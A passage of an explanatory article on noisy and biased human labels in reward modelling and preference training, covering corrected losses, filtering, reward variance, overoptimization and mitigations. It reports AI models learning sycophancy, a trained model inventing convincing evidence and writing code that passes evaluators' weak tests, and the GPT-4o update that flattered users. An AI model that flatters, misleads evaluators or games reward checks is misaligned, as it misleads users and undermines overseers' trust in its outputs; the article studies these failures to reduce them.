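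| Training method | Clean labels | 40% noise, ordinary loss | 40% noise, label smoothing | 40% noise, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction worked very well here, but the task was easy. The researchers had removed pairs that were close in quality, and the flips were exactly the kind the formula assumes. When Nishimori and colleagues gave the method the true noise rate on Anthropic's dialogue data, it scored 79.7% at 40% noise, compared with 79.6% for ordinary DPO. The correction may have made little difference there because random flips mostly shrink the gaps between answers without changing their order. Undoing the shrinkage moves the model further from its starting point, which is enough to make a film review more positive but doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more helpful.

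Nishimori and colleagues recommend a different kind of loss that doesn't require knowing the noise rate. In their best version in the dialogue tests, the loss $\ell$ is the probability the model gives to the losing answer. The losses for a label and its opposite add up to 1, so if labels are flipped at random with probability $e$, the average loss is $(1-e)\ell + e(1-\ell) = e + (1-2e)\ell$. The model that minimises $\ell$ also minimises this average. The loss on a single label is also at most 1, whereas the ordinary loss for a confident mistake has no limit.

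At 40% noise, this loss reached 82.1% on Anthropic's data, 2.5 points above DPO, and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, 5.2 points above. Without added flips, it was already ahead by 1.3 and 3 points, perhaps because the original labels contained mistakes. The trade-off is that it recovers only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them. The guarantee also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic because people confuse similar answers more often.

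The choice of loss matters less when there are few errors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* compared the usual reward model with a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. In simulations with 5% to 38% of labels wrong, the usual model did better when fewer than about 10% were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors increased.

### Filtering suspicious labels

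Developers can discard labels that look wrong instead of changing the loss. A common method is to score both answers with an existing reward model and drop the pair if the preferred answer doesn't score clearly higher. *PORT* (2026) lists drawbacks including extra computation, the risk of copying the reward model's mistakes, and the loss of a whole pair when only a few words in it are the problem.

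Discarding noisy labels helps only if the remaining labels are accurate enough to make up for the lost data. At a 30% noise rate, each label carries at most 16% of the information in a noise-free label. A filter that removes half the labels must therefore at least double that figure, to 32%, for the rest, which means cutting their noise rate to below 22%. If the filter cut it only to 25%, the developer would do better to keep all the labels.

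*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows both sides of this trade-off in simulated robots. It tests a filter that ignores labels when they conflict strongly with the predictions of several reward models. On walking and running tasks with labels from 100 crowd workers, the filter raised the average score to 67.3, from 60.7 for a similarly simple reward model without it. On five tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons, the average barely changed (62.5 with the filter, 62.7 without), and the score fell on three. The researchers suspect that the labels for those tasks were fairly consistent, so the filter was removing labels for comparisons that really were close.

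The filter helped more as more labels were flipped. Every 10 points of added noise lowered the filtered model's score by about 2.5 points, compared with 6.8 for a more sophisticated model without a filter. The sophisticated model scored ten points higher with no added noise, so the filtered one overtook it only after 20 points of added noise. A developer who doesn't know the noise rate therefore can't tell which model would score higher.

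### Learning the noise from a small clean set

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate a separate noise rate for every item. The method applies to labels of single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, not to comparisons between answers.

A small network reads each answer and predicts two probabilities, $\mu$ that a good answer has received a bad label and $\nu$ that a bad answer has received a good one. With a good label counted as 1 and a bad one as 0, the method then estimates the true label as

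$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{label} - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.1, a thumbs-up counts as 1.29 and a thumbs-down as −0.14. A truly good answer gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time and a thumbs-down 20% of the time, so its average score is 1.

To train the network, the researchers match the noisy answers with clean ones using optimal transport, a method for turning one collection of points into another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching two answers is larger if their content differs or if the estimated label differs from the clean one. The network adjusts its noise rates to reduce the total penalty, so the estimated labels of noisy answers end up close to the checked labels of clean answers with similar content. The reward model then trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss like the one above, using each item's own noise rates.

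Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
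| Corrected loss, one noise rate for all items | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best of 20 other methods | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a rate for each item mattered more than the correction itself. The improvement also extended to the trained system. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B using reward models trained on the safety dataset, then ran HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests. Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with the best rival method tested and 0.79 with CleanRM.

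The simulated noise probably favoured the method. The researchers set each item's chance of a wrong label using another reward model's predictions, so the chance depended on features that a network can recognise in the text. Errors that contractors make when they lose concentration can't be recognised this way. The comparison also left out a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels added.

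### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

These methods aim to make the reward model more accurate, meaning that it ranks a larger share of pairs correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy alone doesn't ensure that the policy improves. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the policy's average, so the distance between scores matters as well as their order.

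Suppose the chatbot that converts oven temperatures gives the right answer half the time. A reward model that scores right answers 0.51 and wrong ones 0.49 is perfectly accurate, but it puts each right answer only 0.01 above the average score. Another reward model sometimes misjudges poems but scores these right and wrong answers 0.9 and 0.1. It puts each right answer 0.4 above the average, so on this question it pushes the chatbot towards the right answer 40 times as strongly.

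Razin and colleagues measure the distance with reward variance, the variance of the scores across outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Accuracy does nothing to shorten it.

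In one set of experiments, researchers used an existing reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained five imperfect reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by compressing the original model's scores without changing their order. They then used each of the six to train a policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The compressed model was 100% accurate, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. The imperfect model with the highest variance, 0.63, ranked 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. The compressed model improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate models.

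After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general, because these figures come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the point. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

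Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With the imperfect models, true quality stopped rising sooner and could start to fall, because the policy began to exploit their mistakes. High variance can't compensate for poor accuracy. In a test with publicly available reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality. If a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, the distances between its scores don't matter, and a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

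Random label noise makes the reward model rank answers wrongly when there is too little data, and it shrinks the gaps between scores even when there is plenty. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can only partly repair the shrinkage, because large gaps shrink more than small ones. Razin and colleagues didn't test noisy labels, so how much the shrinkage slows training in practice is an open question.

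Developers also can't rely on a reward model's position on a public leaderboard. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly identical scores to another's. In the experiments, the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

### What to buy with a fixed budget

The information formula gives a rough comparison of ways to spend money on labels. The prices and error rates here are illustrative assumptions. A crowd worker's comparison costs $1 and is wrong 30% of the time, and an expert's costs $5 and is wrong 15% of the time. A better interface, perhaps one that helps people find the differences between two answers, cuts the crowd worker's error rate to 25% and raises the cost to $1.30. The last column adds $5 for preparing each pair of answers.

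| Option | Noise rate | Information kept | Per dollar | Per dollar, with $5 preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd label | 30% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.027 |
| Majority of three crowd labels | 21.6% | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.040 |
| One expert label | 15% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| One crowd label, better screen | 25% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.040 |

If pairs cost nothing to prepare, the better screen is the best purchase. With $10,000, it buys the equivalent of about 1,900 clean labels, compared with 1,600 from ordinary crowd labels and 980 from experts. The majority vote does badly because it uses three labels on one pair and records 3–0 and 2–1 votes as the same result. Keeping the vote counts would help only a little, raising its yield from 0.11 to about 0.12 clean-label equivalents per dollar.

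The ranking is sensitive to the assumptions. Expert labels overtake ordinary crowd labels when the crowd noise rate exceeds about 34%, the point at which $(1-2e)^2$ falls below 0.49/5 = 0.098. A developer would need several hundred checked labels to distinguish 30% from 34% with any confidence. When each pair costs $5 to prepare, the expert is already the best choice at 30%, because a careless label also wastes the money spent on preparation.

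The calculation fails if annotators make the same errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 comparisons concern drug doses, which the crowd always gets wrong, and random errors affect 22% of the rest. The crowd's overall noise rate is still about 30%, so the table doesn't change. On the drug questions, however, the noise rate is 100% and $1-2e$ is $-1$. The minus sign shows that the labels are reversed, but squaring removes it, so $(1-2e)^2$ is 1, the same as for perfect labels.

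## How shared errors grow during training

Random slips weaken what a reward model learns from annotators. When annotators share an error, training can turn a slight bias into a strong habit. Suppose the chatbot that converts oven temperatures has two ways of answering. One is a bare "356 °F", which is right. The other explains the method, gives the wrong figure of 324 °F and ends with "Happy baking!" Few annotators check the arithmetic, and 55% of them prefer the friendly reply. More labels then make the wrong conclusion more certain:

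| Number of labels | Chance that most of them favour the wrong reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

With enough labels, the reward model scores the friendly reply about 0.2 points higher, since that is the Bradley–Terry gap for a 55% preference. The policy then does more than copy the annotators' 55%. In theory, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model is

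$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is again the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives each reply half the time, the trained model gives the wrong one 55% of the time when $\tau$ is 1, 88% when it is 0.1 and 98% when it is 0.05. The average reward rises throughout. A developer who instead samples eight replies and keeps the highest-scoring one will get the wrong temperature 255 times in 256, because even a tiny gap decides the choice.

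Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism for answers that endorse a user's false belief. They prove that training makes such answers more common exactly when their average value of $e^{r/\tau}$ is higher than for answers that correct the user. With a weak penalty, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can therefore outweigh many with low scores. The result also depends on how often the starting model makes the error. If it gave the wrong temperature only 1% of the time, the same reward gap with $\tau$ at 0.1 would raise that to 7%, not 88%.

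### Agreement, length and confidence

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models scored the endorsements higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies to those questions, having more candidates led to more agreement with the user's mistake. On the other questions, it led to more corrections.

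The reward models favoured the truth on most questions but failed on a large minority. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it doesn't establish that annotators caused the failures. However, Shapira and colleagues cite separate evidence that people have this bias. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

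A preference for agreement is one of several shared biases. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or long. Reward models also have biases that annotators don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how reward models and people judged pairs of answers altered to change one feature, such as length or jargon. The models departed most from human preferences on vagueness and jargon, and least on structure, such as the use of lists. Their preference for agreeable answers was about as strong as people's, which suggests they may have learned it from human judgments. Better labels might remove that bias, but a preference for jargon that people don't share probably has to be fixed in the reward model.

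### Overoptimization

Continuing to train a system against an imperfect reward model eventually makes the system worse, which researchers call overoptimization. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters again defined true quality. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, optimized a GPT-3 policy against those, and tracked the policy's scores from both the gold model and the smaller ones.

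The smaller model's score kept rising, while true quality rose, levelled off and then fell. The researchers described the curves using $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies:

$$\text{best of } n:\quad R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\quad R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, $\alpha$ sets how fast $R$ rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it turns down. The first curve is a parabola. With illustrative values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.90 points of quality, the best of 1,400 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

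Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the quality the policy reached at a given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

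Independent random error can't easily explain the fall in quality. If a reward score is true quality plus random error of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, then half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that the policy moves beyond the kinds of answer in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will eventually produce answers that are far too long. They had seen this in other experiments.

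DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

More recent work connects the amount of useful training to the amount of data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

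$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This form explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It implies that developers should let the policy move further as they collect more data, but only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\log M$ by half and the achievable gain by about 22%.

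The 2022 and 2026 experiments both defined the judge as correct, so they measured only the reward model's errors in predicting the judge's verdicts. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation. If real annotators share an error, their approval can keep rising along with the reward while quality falls.

### How often annotators accepted wrong answers

Wen and colleagues measured annotators' approval and correctness separately. They had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. On questions about a long story, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often they accepted answers that were wrong, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

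| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model fitted to chatbot users' votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model hardly became more accurate, but its mistakes became harder to catch. It invented more convincing evidence about the stories and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The researchers chose the programming reward to imitate people who, in a pilot study, had written only two or three simple tests per program. The reward itself wasn't based on human labels.

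A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, casts doubt on what caused the change. The original training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model received none of the story. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the way to earn reward was to sound correct. The re-examination fixed both problems, switched to a newer language model and used the reward model based on users' votes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the re-examination restored the cuts, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

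They didn't repeat the human evaluations. The acceptance rates are therefore still good evidence that a three-minute check misses many persuasive mistakes, but little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

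OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the clicks, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

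Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' clicks. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model will earn more reward in training and then look better in the trial. Shapira and colleagues suggest that users might be especially prone to this because someone rating answers to their own question may share the misconception in it, whereas a separate annotator may not. They predict that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

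OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and restored the previous version of the model over the next two days. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try models earlier, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

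### Votes are not a better standard

Developers might hope to correct annotators' biases by studying what people respond to in ordinary life. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and grouped them into four levels of engagement. Then they asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

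When aiming for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more striking language and slightly less explicit reasoning. A program that learned to rank the models' answers by their intended level of engagement did not work on real answers (a correlation of −0.07). The pattern the paper calls "AI preference" reflects what the models associate with popularity, not what annotators choose.

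In a smaller test of people's preferences, a hundred annotators compared AI answers with real ones and said which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the plain AI answers 60.4% of the time, even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3% of comparisons. A version edited to explain less won 67.4% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues never posted the AI answers on the sites, so nobody knows whether those answers would have attracted more votes than the real ones.

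Annotators could clearly disagree with the votes and still be right. Votes depend partly on who saw an answer and when, and people may upvote a moving story that isn't true. A chatbot trained on votes might become less long-winded but more manipulative.

### Telling an error from a shared taste

Many shared preferences are legitimate. People may like a list because it is easier to follow, or a friendly tone because it is pleasant. Removing every preference that annotators share would remove most of what a model can learn from them. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, says that the effects of style are hard to separate from what users really prefer.

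Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to separate errors from real preferences. If people prefer a padded answer to the same answer without the padding, they are responding to length, not extra content. The next step is to supply what annotators lacked and ask again, as with coded insults that some of them miss. If support for the 324 °F reply drops from 55% to 5% once annotators do the calculation, their original preference was an error by their own standards. If both replies give 356 °F and people still choose the one with "Happy baking!", they like that phrase.

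To check for sycophancy, developers should look at questions where the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They can also check whether a preference predicts behavior outside the rating task, such as whether the person follows the advice or comes back for more. Ghafouri and colleagues list predicting real choices as one sign of a genuine preference. This test has limits, because people can keep returning to something they later regret.

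Some disagreements will remain after all these checks. A user who knows that a poem is bad may still want to hear that it is good. The developer has to decide whether a chatbot should call the poem good, because more accurate labels can't settle that question.

### Controls for length, style and agreement

If a preference for length does turn out to be an error, a developer can include length in the Bradley–Terry formula:

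$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\right]}}$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's length and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on annotators' choices. The developer estimates $\gamma$ along with the scores, then uses only the scores $r$ in training. If good answers are usually longer, the formula may attribute some of their quality to length and remove too much. It also leaves other weaknesses in place. In the 2024 experiments on DPO and similar methods, a length correction didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

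Better comparisons may reduce several style biases together. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model was right on only 42.1% of these, which is worse than guessing, but on 88.9% of pairs in which style favoured the better answer. The 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million checked comparisons was right on 86.5% of the hard pairs and 97.0% of the others. They changed both the data and the underlying language model, so the checking may not explain all of the improvement. In an earlier experiment of theirs, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve their initial reward model, which suggests that quantity alone wasn't the reason.

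Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the oven example, subtracting 0.2 from the wrong reply's reward would exactly cancel the annotators' bias. They prove that their penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from increasing. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a program to detect when an answer endorses a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

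### Delayed feedback, audits and fresh labels

Asking for a judgment later can reveal errors that nobody notices at first. A cook who rates the temperature after the cake comes out will probably not give 324 °F a thumbs-up. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them and asking for feedback in hindsight. The quality of that feedback depends on the simulation. If 324 °F is also treated as correct in the simulation, the simulated cake will turn out well and the feedback won't reveal the error.

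Expert audits are most useful on the outputs with the highest reward, because training makes those more common. Developers can save several versions of the policy during training, give experts a sample of each version's high-scoring answers, and stop training if the experts' approval falls as the reward rises. Detecting a fall in approval from 80% to 70% takes roughly 300 answers from each version. The experts also need time and tools, since Wen and colleagues' experienced evaluators missed most of the trained model's wrong answers about stories. Audits help only if the company acts on them. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that user trials missed, but the company overruled them.

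Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs and update the reward model, which corrects its mistakes about answers unlike those in the original data. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then under simplifying assumptions the final gain in quality increases by

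$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Four rounds therefore add twice as much as two. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

Fresh labels correct the reward model's estimate of what annotators want, but not the annotators' own errors. They could even reinforce those errors if the policy has learned to make mistakes that people find convincing. If the annotators still don't check the arithmetic, they will prefer 324 °F in every new round, so some of the new labels have to come from people who do check it.
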